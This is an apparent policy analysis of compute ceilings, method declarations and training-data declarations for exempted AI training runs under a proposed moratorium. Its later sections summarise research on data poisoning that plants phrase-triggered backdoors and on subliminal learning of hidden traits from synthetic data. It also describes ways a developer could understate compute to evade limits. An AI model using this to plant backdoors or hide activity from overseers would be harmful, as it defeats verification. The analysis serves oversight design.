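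Two of the JRC study's simplifications would be risky under a moratorium. The first lets developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. For the example run, 20% is 6 x 10^23 FLOP, six times the MIRI draft's post-training cap. The second counts only the largest model when a developer combines existing models into a mixture of experts. A developer could join ten models of 9 x 10^23 FLOP each and declare 9 x 10^23, just under the Strict Threshold, after using ten times as much. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide compute but see no evidence that companies do it. However, they had a notification rule in mind, and a ban would give developers a much stronger reason to hide compute this way.

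### The ceiling and the margin of error

The Commission accepts an estimate if the company believes it is accurate to within 30%. For the example run, 30% is 9 x 10^23 FLOP, almost as much as the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP allows for an entire run. A developer whose estimate is just below the threshold could exceed it without knowing. To be sure of staying under it with a 30% error, the developer would have to plan for no more than about 7.7 x 10^23 FLOP.

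The gap between the two methods can be larger still. Erben and colleagues compared 23 estimates and found an average difference of a factor of 1.4, and they cite earlier work that found a maximum of about 2. Some of the gap comes from honest differences in what each method includes. For example, many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. If they repeat the whole prediction step, they perform 8 FLOP per weight per token instead of 6. The Commission lets them leave these repeated operations out of their count, even though the chips still perform them.

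Erben and colleagues would average the two estimates, using the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex. The choice matters little in practice. For estimates of 3 x 10^24 and 4.2 x 10^24 FLOP, both give about 3.5 x 10^24. An average works for a regulator who wants the best single guess, but it is less suitable for a ceiling because a developer can lower it by understating either estimate. An authority could instead use the higher figure and let the developer explain the gap. It would also need to act on smaller mismatches than Erben and colleagues suggest. They treat a tenfold mismatch as implausible enough to be evidence of non-compliance, but a tenfold error in the example run would mean 3 x 10^25 FLOP.

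The allowed margin of error should narrow over the course of the run. Before training, the developer has to guess its utilisation and the number of restarts, but once training starts, the software counts every token. A 30% margin might be acceptable in a first application, but the closing figure should be accurate to within a few percent.

That may be difficult to achieve across a whole company. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing by purpose, in chip-hours. They argue that their basic method would not work against companies determined to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. For the example run of 2.1 million chip-hours, a 6% error would be about 127,000 chip-hours, or 1.8 x 10^23 FLOP.

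The developer of the example run might declare a plan of 3 x 10^24 FLOP and ask for a ceiling of 3.3 x 10^24, which would leave room for about eight and a half days of repeated work. The ceiling has to be in FLOP because a limit on chips and days is too loose. If utilisation turned out to be 50%, the planned training would finish in 69 days, and a developer who continued to day 86 would reach 3.8 x 10^24 FLOP.

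Neither version of the MIRI draft has a rule for an exempted run that exceeds its ceiling. The state's duty to halt and report a run over the limit would presumably apply, since the exemption never covered the excess. Stopping the chips doesn't undo the extra training, so the authority could also make the developer go back to the last checkpoint below the ceiling and give up the later ones. This should rarely be necessary, because a developer can set its software to stop automatically at a given total, which would also make a large overshoot hard to explain as an accident.

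### Algorithmic progress and Anthropic's figures

All of these rules concern how much compute a developer uses, and new evidence suggests that this is a weaker guide to capability than regulators had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

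backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply adds that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

Anthropic has also changed its policy advice. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss capable models and that the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently. In 2025, Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models. By Anthropic's figures, the higher threshold would have excluded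 most of its 2026 releases.

The disclosure also weakens one of the checks that Erben and colleagues propose, which is to investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. An authority that had applied this test to Claude, using public estimates, might have suspected Anthropic of hiding compute when the company had found better methods. The test is still worth running, because an authority would want to know about hidden compute or better methods. But an unexpectedly good result isn't enough by itself to prove that the declared FLOP figure is false.

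Scher and colleagues cite a trend of threefold gains in efficiency each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold. Suppose the developer of the example run receives its exemption and waits a year before training. With the same 3 x 10^24 FLOP, it could build a model that would have taken 9 x 10^24 FLOP when the exemption was granted on the lower estimate, or 1.8 x 10^25 on the higher one. A moratorium that restricted research on algorithms would presumably slow this down, but developers would still have the methods they had already found. An exemption in FLOP therefore needs a fixed training method as well as an end date, because otherwise the same budget allows a more capable model every month.

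backslashN worries that falling compute needs could soon make small, unmonitored clusters dangerous. For now there is a wide gap. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100 chips, would take about 500 years to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and five years to perform 10^24. At a sixfold gain each year, though, the compute needed for a given capability would fall from the first figure to the second in about two and a half years.

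Developers could make up for the weakness of FLOP by declaring an expected result alongside it. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pre-training. If an exempted developer declared its expected loss on an agreed set of texts and the model did much better, the authority would know that the method was stronger than expected. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. In particular, it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, through which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

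A budget for one run also leaves out the research that made the run efficient. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million H100-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but some pays for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in research compute explains much of the company's recent speed-up, and that this finding favours rules restricting such compute. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45, so doubling the compute alone speeds up progress by about 37%. An exempted developer could keep to 3 x 10^24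 FLOP for its medical model and use far more compute to find better ways to train the next one, unless the authority also required it to declare its experiments.

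## Declaring model architecture, algorithms and training code

A FLOP ceiling reliably limits a model's capability only while the training method stays the same, so an exemption has to describe the method too. The description could range from a single line to the complete source code. More detail lets the authority check more, but it also means more people learn how to train a strong model.

### Four levels of detail

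The table lists four levels of disclosure, from least to most revealing. The design figures are invented, like the rest of the example run.

| Level | What the developer would declare | What the authority could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model type and size | A transformer with 50 billion weights | Whether the compute budget is roughly plausible |
| Full design | 60 layers of width 8,192, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens | The number of weights |
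| Training recipe | Optimiser, learning rates, number format, order of the data, reinforcement learning method | Whether the method is a known one |
| Complete code | Every program and settings file for the run | Whether the description is accurate |

The authority can calculate the number of weights itself from the full design. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a standard design, each layer has about 12 x width² weights, so 60 layers of width 8,192 have about 48.3 billion. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back add 2 x 100,000 x 8,192, or 1.6 billion, for a total of about 50 billion.

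The recipe includes the optimiser (the rule for turning measured errors into changes to the weights) and many settings that engineers find by trial and error. The example model's weights would fill about 100 gigabytes, but most of its recipe could fit on a few pages, which makes it easy to declare and to steal.

Code removes the ambiguity of a written description only if the developer includes the settings files. A few numbers in those files can determine whether the same program trains a small dense model or a large mixture of experts.

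### What the existing texts require

Both versions of the MIRI draft require reporting all the training code. The duty in *Article IV* of the book version applies only to runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, so applying it to an exempted run is an inference. The November version, by Scher and colleagues, sets no upper limit, so its reporting duty, read literally, covers every run above the Monitored Threshold, including the example run.

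Under the November version, inspectors also check the code against a list of approved methods, the AI Technique Whitelist. The book version's article on training has no such list.

Neither version defines "training code". A developer's own programs usually depend on public libraries with millions of lines of code, which nobody could read in full within a 30-day review. A workable definition would cover the developer's own code, the settings files and the exact version of each library.

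European law requires much less. The AI Act's *Annex XI* requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document the architecture, the number of parameters, the training techniques, and the main design choices with the reasons for them, but it does not require code. Companies can use the *Model Documentation Form* from the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for complying with the Act. The form recommends 20 words on the architecture, 100 on the design, 400 on the training process, and 200 on the reasons for key choices.

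The form's sample answer describes a model that starts from random weights, learns to predict the next word using the Adam optimiser, and is then trained on human preferences. That description would fit many language models. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, receives even this information only on request.

If the documents are insufficient, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, *Article 92* of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model and request access, including to source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which is now in force, that access can extend to the weights and the hosting infrastructure, up to everything the company's own employees can access. Most companies provide only a short description, though a few may have to give this full access. A moratorium could not rely on a short description followed by later access, because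 the authority has to judge the method before there is a model to evaluate.

In the United States, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced as S. 2938, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. On request, developers would have to hand over:

- the system's underlying code
- its training data
- its weights
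- the interface engine or other implementation
- detailed information about its training and architecture

The bill defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so the department could apparently ask for the code before training begins. The bill does not limit which methods a developer may use.

### The case for declaring the method

Algorithms improve every year, so a fixed FLOP ceiling permits increasingly capable models, and some methods use so little compute that they barely add to a FLOP total. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, an open model whose makers published how they trained it. One step, direct preference optimisation, taught the model to favour the better of two answers. It took about 5 x 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 x 10^25 for the original training, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

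That gain is small, but Erben and colleagues warn that techniques that use similarly little compute can significantly improve particular abilities. Counted as a separate run, this step would be a twentieth of the Monitored Threshold, so the MIRI draft would not require anyone to report it. An exemption could instead require the developer to declare every later training step on the exempted model, whatever its size.

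The authority also needs to know the model's design to check the compute budget. In the formula 6 x P x D, P is the number of active weights, but the Code of Practice form records the total number. Using that total would overstate the compute of the earlier 500-billion-weight mixture of experts tenfold. The factor of 6 can also change. For example, each weight that a developer freezes, or leaves unchanged during training, takes four FLOP per token. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers supply a formula for each phase of training, with diagrams of how data moves between phases, so that a regulator can repeat the calculation.

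A training method can be dangerous even if the first model trained with it is harmless. The November version restricts research that would dramatically reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, and research on spreading training across sites outside monitored facilities. Success at either would weaken the moratorium everywhere. Developers may be drawn to testing such methods in an exempted run, because few other lawful runs are large enough to show how they perform at scale. A developer could train a genuine medical model, stay within its ceiling, and still come away with a technique that let an undeclared run use a tenth of the compute. Electricity records would not reveal this, and tests of the finished model might not either. Looking for such techniques is a better reason to read the code than checking compute, which requires only the design.

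### Trade secrets and the spread of methods

AI companies guard their methods closely. Erben and colleagues note that developers may regard architecture and training data size as proprietary, but that hardware utilisation is typically less sensitive. Of the reasoning model developers they named in 2025, only DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training.

A moratorium would reduce the value of these trade secrets. A competitor that obtained a better training method could not lawfully use it in a large run without showing its own code to inspectors. The method would still be useful for small runs and for a government with hidden chips, and it would regain its commercial value once the moratorium ended. Limiting who can read a declaration is therefore reasonable, but trade secrecy is a weak reason not to require one.

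A more serious objection is that declarations could spread training methods, which would undermine the moratorium's purpose. An authority that collected the code of every exempted run would hold one of the world's best collections of training methods, and a single theft could release all of it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and accept this as a drawback of their plan. Their draft also forbids states to share or publish prohibited research, but if a declaration contained a prohibited method, reporting it would pass that method on.

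Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based compute figures partly for this reason. These figures are simple, work for any training technique, and keep the developer's methods private. They are a good way to find out how much compute a company used, but they cannot show whether it used a permitted method. Erben and colleagues still want both estimates, and would have companies keep architecture specifications, including parameter counts and activation patterns, ready for the regulator. Their argument is stronger against routine disclosure of the recipe and the code than against disclosure of the design.

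### Reading code on site

Scher and colleagues would let the authority's staff review code at the training facility or through an approved secure channel, but would bar them from removing data or storage devices. This makes it hard to copy a large body of code, but an inspector expert enough to recognise a new training method could probably remember it and describe it to a colleague.

The choice of inspectors therefore matters as much as the locked room. When the European Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, it checks whether they share owners, managers or staff with the company, and whether they have had contracts with it over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert who isn't independent. A similar rule would keep a competitor's consultants away from the example run's code. It would help less with the MIRI draft's inspectors, who represent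 the American and Chinese governments.

Reading the code on site also leaves the authority without a copy of what it approved. If the developer later changed the code, returning inspectors could compare it only with their notes and memories.

### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment can fill that gap by fixing the contents of a file on a given date without revealing them. The developer puts the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

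For the example run, the procedure could work as follows:

1. The developer puts its code and settings into one archive, adds a long random number, and calculates the fingerprint.
2. It files the fingerprint with the authority and keeps the archive and the random number.
3. When inspectors want to check the code, the developer produces both, and the inspectors calculate the fingerprint again.
4. If the fingerprints match, the code is the same as on the day of filing.

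The random number prevents guessing. Without it, someone who knew that a settings file contained one of a million likely combinations could calculate the fingerprint of each one and look for the match.

A developer can also reveal one file and keep the others private. It calculates a fingerprint for each file, combines the fingerprints in pairs, calculates a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until one remains. With 4,096 files this takes 12 rounds. To prove later that a file belonged to the set, the developer shows that file and 12 of the other fingerprints. Choosing files at random is a poor way for inspectors to look for a forbidden method. If the method is in one file and they read 50 of the 4,096, they have about a 1% chance of finding it.

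Cryptographic commitments to the code work better if inspectors also read all of it on site. Inspectors could read the code before approving it, record its hash on the approval form, and later use the hash to check that the code hasn't changed. The MIRI draft's rule against removing data would need an exception for the 64-character hash.

A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the chips ran the code. Proving that would require repeating part of the training and comparing the results. An authority also can't tell from a fingerprint whether a method is on an approved list. The Code of Practice uses fingerprints for a more modest purpose, as evidence that a distributed model is authentic.

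### Declaring only departures from a known method

Much of any training method is public knowledge, so a developer could name a published method and declare only its changes. Under a similar rule in the Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, a company that modifies somebody else's model has to document only the modification. The developer of the example run might name Tülu's published method for post-training and list five changes to it. Inspectors could then spend their time on those changes.

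Declaring a model by its departures from a published reference works well if inspectors also have the code, because software can compare the code with the reference and mark every difference. Without the code, the authority has to trust the developer to report each departure, and a dishonest developer would leave out any that mattered.

### The approved-methods list

Under the November version, developers may use only approved methods in runs above the Monitored Threshold. Scher and colleagues' broad definition of the methods used to create frontier models covers architectures, optimisers, ways of preparing and generating data, ways of dividing work among chips, and training algorithms, including those for post-training. It excludes techniques that do not change the weights, such as prompting. The list of approved methods would presumably have the same scope, but the draft contains no sample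 entries.

An entry for a permitted algorithm would be hard to word because a broad term like "reinforcement learning" would allow almost any new algorithm of that kind, while naming one exact program would forbid harmless corrections. A reasonable compromise would be to list reference code with a permitted range for each setting.

A list of permitted methods would ease the problem of trade secrets, because developers would need to know what was on it. If the listed methods were public, code that complied with the list would reveal engineering work and settings but few new ideas. A company with a better private method would have to leave it unused or ask the authority to list it, which would reveal it to competitors. The authority should therefore be reluctant to list anything that isn't already widely known.

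The technical body maintains the list, and either the United States or China can veto a change. In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change compute thresholds, the size of monitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days. The draft doesn't mention the list among these powers, but if a listed method turned out to be dangerous, the Director-General could perhaps classify work on it as restricted research.

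The draft also has no rule for runs already under way when the authority removes a method from the list. If the authority removed one of the example run's methods on October 10, the developer would already have used almost 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP. The authority could hold each run to the list as it stood on the day the run was approved, and pause the run only if the method posed a serious danger. The draft's power to pause training depends on monitoring that shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, so it might not cover a danger discovered elsewhere.

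The evidence for adding a new method would have to come from runs below 10^22 FLOP. Runs this small may understate how well a method works at full scale, as with mixtures of experts.

Safety research would suffer most. The carveout clause allows runs above the Strict Threshold, but it doesn't mention unlisted methods. A laboratory with a new method for training honest models would apparently need both an exemption for the size of the run and a listing for the method. Once the method was listed, every other developer could use it too. Permission to use a method in one named run would avoid this, but the draft has no such provision.

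### Who may see a declaration

The two versions of the MIRI draft treat confidentiality in opposite ways. Under the book version, declarations stay secret unless the authority finds a violation. If it does, it gives every treaty party enough information to judge whether the violation occurred. This works when a developer has exceeded its FLOP ceiling, because the evidence is mostly numbers. But if a developer used a forbidden training method, the evidence may include the method itself, and the authority would have to explain it to every government in the treaty.

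Under the November version, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. The drafters assume that neither government would trust the other or rely on the technical body alone. The body must also take precautions to protect commercial secrets, but these can't keep information from the two governments. A European developer would therefore have to disclose its methods to the home governments of its largest competitors. Having inspectors read code on site would help only a little. The technical body would then have no copy to forward, but inspectors from both countries would already have read the code.

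Under a compromise, both governments would receive the compute figures, the names of the listed methods and the code's fingerprint, while the code itself stayed at the site. If the governments suspected a violation, a small group of experts could examine the code there. EU law already has a similar arrangement for companies facing a possible fine. A company can see the Commission's evidence against it, but only named outside lawyers and technical experts may read the unredacted documents, sometimes only at the Commission's premises. These lawyers and experts must tell the Commission if they go to work for the company or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it.

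The rules also differ on whether access is logged. The MIRI draft requires logs when the authority's staff look at training data, which would help to trace a leak. The Commission can order a company to switch off logs of the Commission's access to a model when the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. An authority could reasonably use both rules, with logs when its staff read code and none when they run tests whose content the developer shouldn't see.

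S. 2938 has no confidentiality clause for the code and weights that developers hand over, although it provides for classified testing. Developers would have to rely on general laws about trade secrets and classified information. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has stricter rules. According to Scher and colleagues, its staff have a duty of confidentiality and face criminal penalties for leaks.

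A developer might also discover a better method by accident during an exempted run. The November version would have each state set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such discoveries, which would be safer than describing them in an ordinary notice of change. The reports would still go to the technical body, and through it to the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues compare their research restrictions to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, created it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The best-known test came in 1979, when the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A law that made newly discovered training methods secret would probably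 face the same challenge.

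## Declaring the training data

The same code can train a medical model or a model of virus genetics, depending on the data. The authority would use a data declaration to judge whether the data suit the permitted purpose and whether the developer has excluded hazardous material from them, such as research on making pathogens more infectious. It would also check the token count, which is D in the compute formula 6 x P x D.

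Two existing texts could serve as a starting point. European law requires a short public summary of the training data, while the MIRI draft would give inspectors access to all of the data.

### The European template

The AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary's main purpose is transparency, above all for copyright holders who want to know whether a company used their work. The Commission also hopes it will help with data protection, research and competition.

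| Field | What the company states |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Provider | Name and contact details, and a representative if the company is outside the EU |
| 1.2 Model | Model and version names, any earlier model it modified, date of release in the EU |
| 1.3 Overall data | Types of data (text, images, audio, video, other), a size band for each, kinds of content, latest collection date, languages |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, a general description of the rest |
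| 2.2 Private datasets | For commercially licensed data, only that the company has some and of what type; for other private data, names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| 2.3 Scraped websites | Names, purposes and behaviour of the crawlers, collection period, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the company trained on users' chats or on data from its other services |
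| 2.5 Synthetic data | Whether the company used any, its type, and which models produced it |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books or human-labelled data |
| 3.1 Copyright opt-outs | Steps to respect owners who refuse data mining |
| 3.2 Illegal content | A general description of steps to remove it |
| 3.3 Other processing | Optional |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the company's public data of that type. Small companies can list fewer domains.

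An exemption authority would learn very little from the template. The example run's 10 trillion tokens fall in the middle size band for text, which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion. For a model with 50 billion weights, that band corresponds to 3 x 10^20 to 3 x 10^24 FLOP, which is too wide a range to confirm a compute budget. The Commission leaves out the exact mix of sources, partly to protect trade secrets. Field 3.2 covers illegal material, but virology papers are legal, so a company doesn't have to mention whether it removed them.

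The timing is wrong too, since a company can wait to publish until the model goes on the market. The AI Office may then check whether the company filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether particular content was in the data.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four summaries in January 2026, plus a similar document from Microsoft. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Enforcement began on August 2, and the tally in *GPAI Training Transparency*, kept by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, has reached 80 summaries, with 46 models apparently still lacking one. Many companies have also filled in the template poorly. The lab gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a C or C+ for transparency and mostly a D+ for usefulness.

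The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no company had listed the websites it crawled. Most companies named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. The lab grades strictly, treating optional fields as mandatory, but some of the gaps are in required fields. Blankvoort and colleagues also found that the free-text boxes made summaries hard to compare, which is a good reason to build an exemption declaration around numbers.

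### What an exemption authority would need in addition

No draft specifies the contents of a data declaration for an exempted run, so the additions here are inferred. The most basic one is a table of sources with exact amounts. An invented table for the example run might look like this:

| Source | Distinct tokens | Passes | Training tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | 5.8 trillion | 1 | 5.8 trillion | 58% |
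| Public code and mathematics | 1 trillion | 1 | 1 trillion | 10% |
| Medical journals and textbooks | 200 billion | 5 | 1 trillion | 10% |
| Patient records | 50 billion | 4 | 200 billion | 2% |
| Text written by another model | 2 trillion | 1 | 2 trillion | 20% |
| Total | 9.05 trillion | | 10 trillion | 100% |

Without the number of passes over the data, the compute budget would come out at 2.7 x 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth too low. The developer should also break down each source by subject, since "public web text" could include almost anything. Under the European 3% rule, the developer could leave a public dataset of 200 billion tokens unnamed in this run.

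Only 12% of the mix is plainly medical, but developers usually save their most specialised data for the last stages of training, so those stages are a better guide to the run's purpose than the overall mix. A separate table for each stage would show whether training ended with clinical cases or something else.

Reinforcement learning tasks need a separate list because the model generates most of the text in this phase itself, so a token count would look much the same for diagnostic cases as for computer hacking exercises. The developer would have to declare the tasks, their source and number, and how the software scored the answers. The European template has no dedicated field for computer-checked tasks.

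The developer should also describe its filters precisely, because "filtered for biothreat content" can mean different things. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested two filters on the last stage of its training data. Rejecting every document with at least two terms from a blocklist removed 9.36% of documents. Only 4.96% were removed when a classifier (a small model that sorts text) reviewed the flagged documents first. A useful declaration would include the filter's code and settings, the amount it removed, and its error rate on a test set.

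### Supervised access

The November version of the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, requires the state's report on a run to include all the training data. The book version's *Article IV* does not list the data among the things to report and requires only access to it. The practical difference is probably small, because in both versions the authority's staff see the data under supervision, with logging suited to the data's sensitivity and protections against copying. The authority can refuse the run if the access is insufficient.

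Access to the data lets inspectors check whether the developer's summary is true. The ban on copying matters because 10 trillion tokens is about 40 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives. Reading it all would take one person more than 50,000 years nonstop, so inspectors would depend on software. Neither version specifies whether inspectors may run their own search tools. They would need to, since a dishonest developer could make its own tool skip certain files.

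Patient records complicate a medical exemption, because few hospitals would want American and Chinese government inspectors to read them. The developer could remove names, addresses and dates before training, so that inspectors read the same redacted text the model is trained on. Even then, a rare disease and a small town can be enough to identify someone. A doctor whom both governments accept could read the sampled records and report only whether each one matches its declared category.

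Classified data is harder to declare. A government laboratory might want to train a model on weapons information for a safety evaluation, but it could not show that data to a rival state's inspectors. The draft has no exception for classified data, and the authority could refuse the run for lack of access. Excluding classified data from exempted runs seems the only workable rule, even though it would prevent some legitimate safety research.

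A filter creates a similar problem, because the documents it removes form a ready-made collection of hazardous material. Inspectors need to see some of these documents to judge the filter, but the authority should not keep copies of them.

### How many documents to sample

Inspectors can read a random sample. Suppose that a share f of the documents is undeclared. One random draw misses them with probability 1 - f, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 - f)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

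P = 1 - (1 - f)^n

| Undeclared share | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, inspectors need to draw about 3/f documents, where f is the share of documents that are undeclared. The total number of documents hardly affects this figure. If 0.1% are undeclared, inspectors need about 3,000 draws, which would take 100 hours at two minutes per document and is manageable for a small team.

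The formula holds only if inspectors recognise every undeclared document they draw. If they recognise only half, f is effectively halved, and 3,000 draws give a 78% chance of finding at least one instead of 95%. Some documents may be impossible to recognise. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that some data improve a model's abilities in a field without containing any knowledge of it.

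The sample must also come from the data the developer used for training. A developer could show inspectors a clean archive and train on another one. Requiring the developer to file a fingerprint of the archive before inspectors choose their random numbers would prevent later substitutions. Proving that the archive produced the weights, however, requires recomputing part of the training.

Sampling works well against large omissions. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), each specialised subject, such as virology, made up only about 0.25% of the training tokens, but leaving it out had a measurable effect. If an undeclared subject made up the same share of documents, the chance that a sample of 3,000 documents would include none on that subject is less than one in a thousand.

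Smaller sets can matter too. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of biology text to try to restore knowledge that their filter had kept out. If a developer hid that text among 10 trillion tokens, it would be 0.003% of the total, and inspectors would need almost 100,000 draws, with each document's chance of selection proportional to its length. If the developer put it into a final stage of 50 billion tokens, about 490 draws from that stage would be enough. Inspectors should therefore sample each stage separately and draw more often from documents that the model sees several times.

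Sampling is almost useless against deliberate sabotage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens and found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers, in all of them. If the example run had 10 billion documents, inspectors would need to draw about 120 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 malicious ones.

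### Where synthetic data comes from

Even an inspector who read every document could miss a problem in synthetic data. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from its teacher model through text unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue number sequences. Students trained on the numbers sometimes named cats as their favourite animal.

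The effect also occurs with ordinary language. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like that* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu trained student models on a teacher model's paraphrases of other text. When the teacher preferred dolphins, the students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points if the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points if the text contradicted it. Earlier experiments passed on harmful behaviour in a similar way. Hadley and Gultepe say in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that standard audits of training data would not catch the signal.

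*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of tracing which training data cause subliminal learning, using three models with 1 to 7 billion weights. The best method sometimes worked very well. For a preference for dogs in one model, the 10% of tokens it ranked highest had the same effect as the whole dataset. It was much less reliable for a preference for elephants in the same model, and the researchers could not explain why.

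For now, the better approach is to identify the model that wrote the text and test it directly, which Gisler and colleagues suggest may still be effective. The European template requires the names of models on the market and some information about others, but the AI Accountability Lab found companies' answers about synthetic data ambiguous. An exempted developer should declare each generating model's exact version, the instructions it received and the number of tokens kept, as well as its name and output. The authority would also need access to the model, which could be difficult to get if it belonged to another company.

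How much subliminal learning matters for a large run is uncertain. The evidence comes mainly from students and teachers built on the same model, and results across different models are mixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, ordinary pre-training may carry less risk. Text from a developer's own earlier model still deserves the closest check, since that model is the most likely to share its origins with the new one.

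### Whether filtering removes dangerous abilities

Declaring the training data is worthwhile only if the data predict what the model can do. Recent experiments suggest that they do to a considerable extent, at least for knowledge stored in the model's weights.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on one type of test of biothreat-related knowledge. This test measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Even the more elaborate filter, which used a classifier, took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

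Rathi and Radford filtered medical text, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, out of the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. When they removed whole documents, the largest models predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Removing individual tokens instead lowered that fraction to about 1/7,000. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering also slightly reduced knowledge of biology.

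That side effect would matter for a medical exemption, because vaccine research needs some of the same virology as weapons work. To avoid it, Roland and colleagues propose storing each sensitive subject in a separate module of the model, which the developer can remove before giving the model to ordinary users. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module worked about as well as filtering, and both worked better as models grew. When only some of the sensitive data had labels, removing modules worked far better than filtering. But the complete model would still contain the dangerous knowledge, so the authority would have to protect its weights.

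The results are less reassuring for specialised biological models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, reports on models with 8 million to 3 billion weights trained on protein sequences. Leaving out viral proteins made the larger models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, without harming their predictions for other proteins. But in the largest model, accuracy fell sharply for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and hardly changed for the influenza family. An authority that read "all viral proteins excluded" in a declaration would have overestimated the loss of ability for influenza.

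Further training on permitted data also restored some of the lost ability. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, this closed 63% of the original gap in predicting viral mutations. A declaration of the pre-training data would therefore become less informative with every later round of training, even if no forbidden document entered the data.

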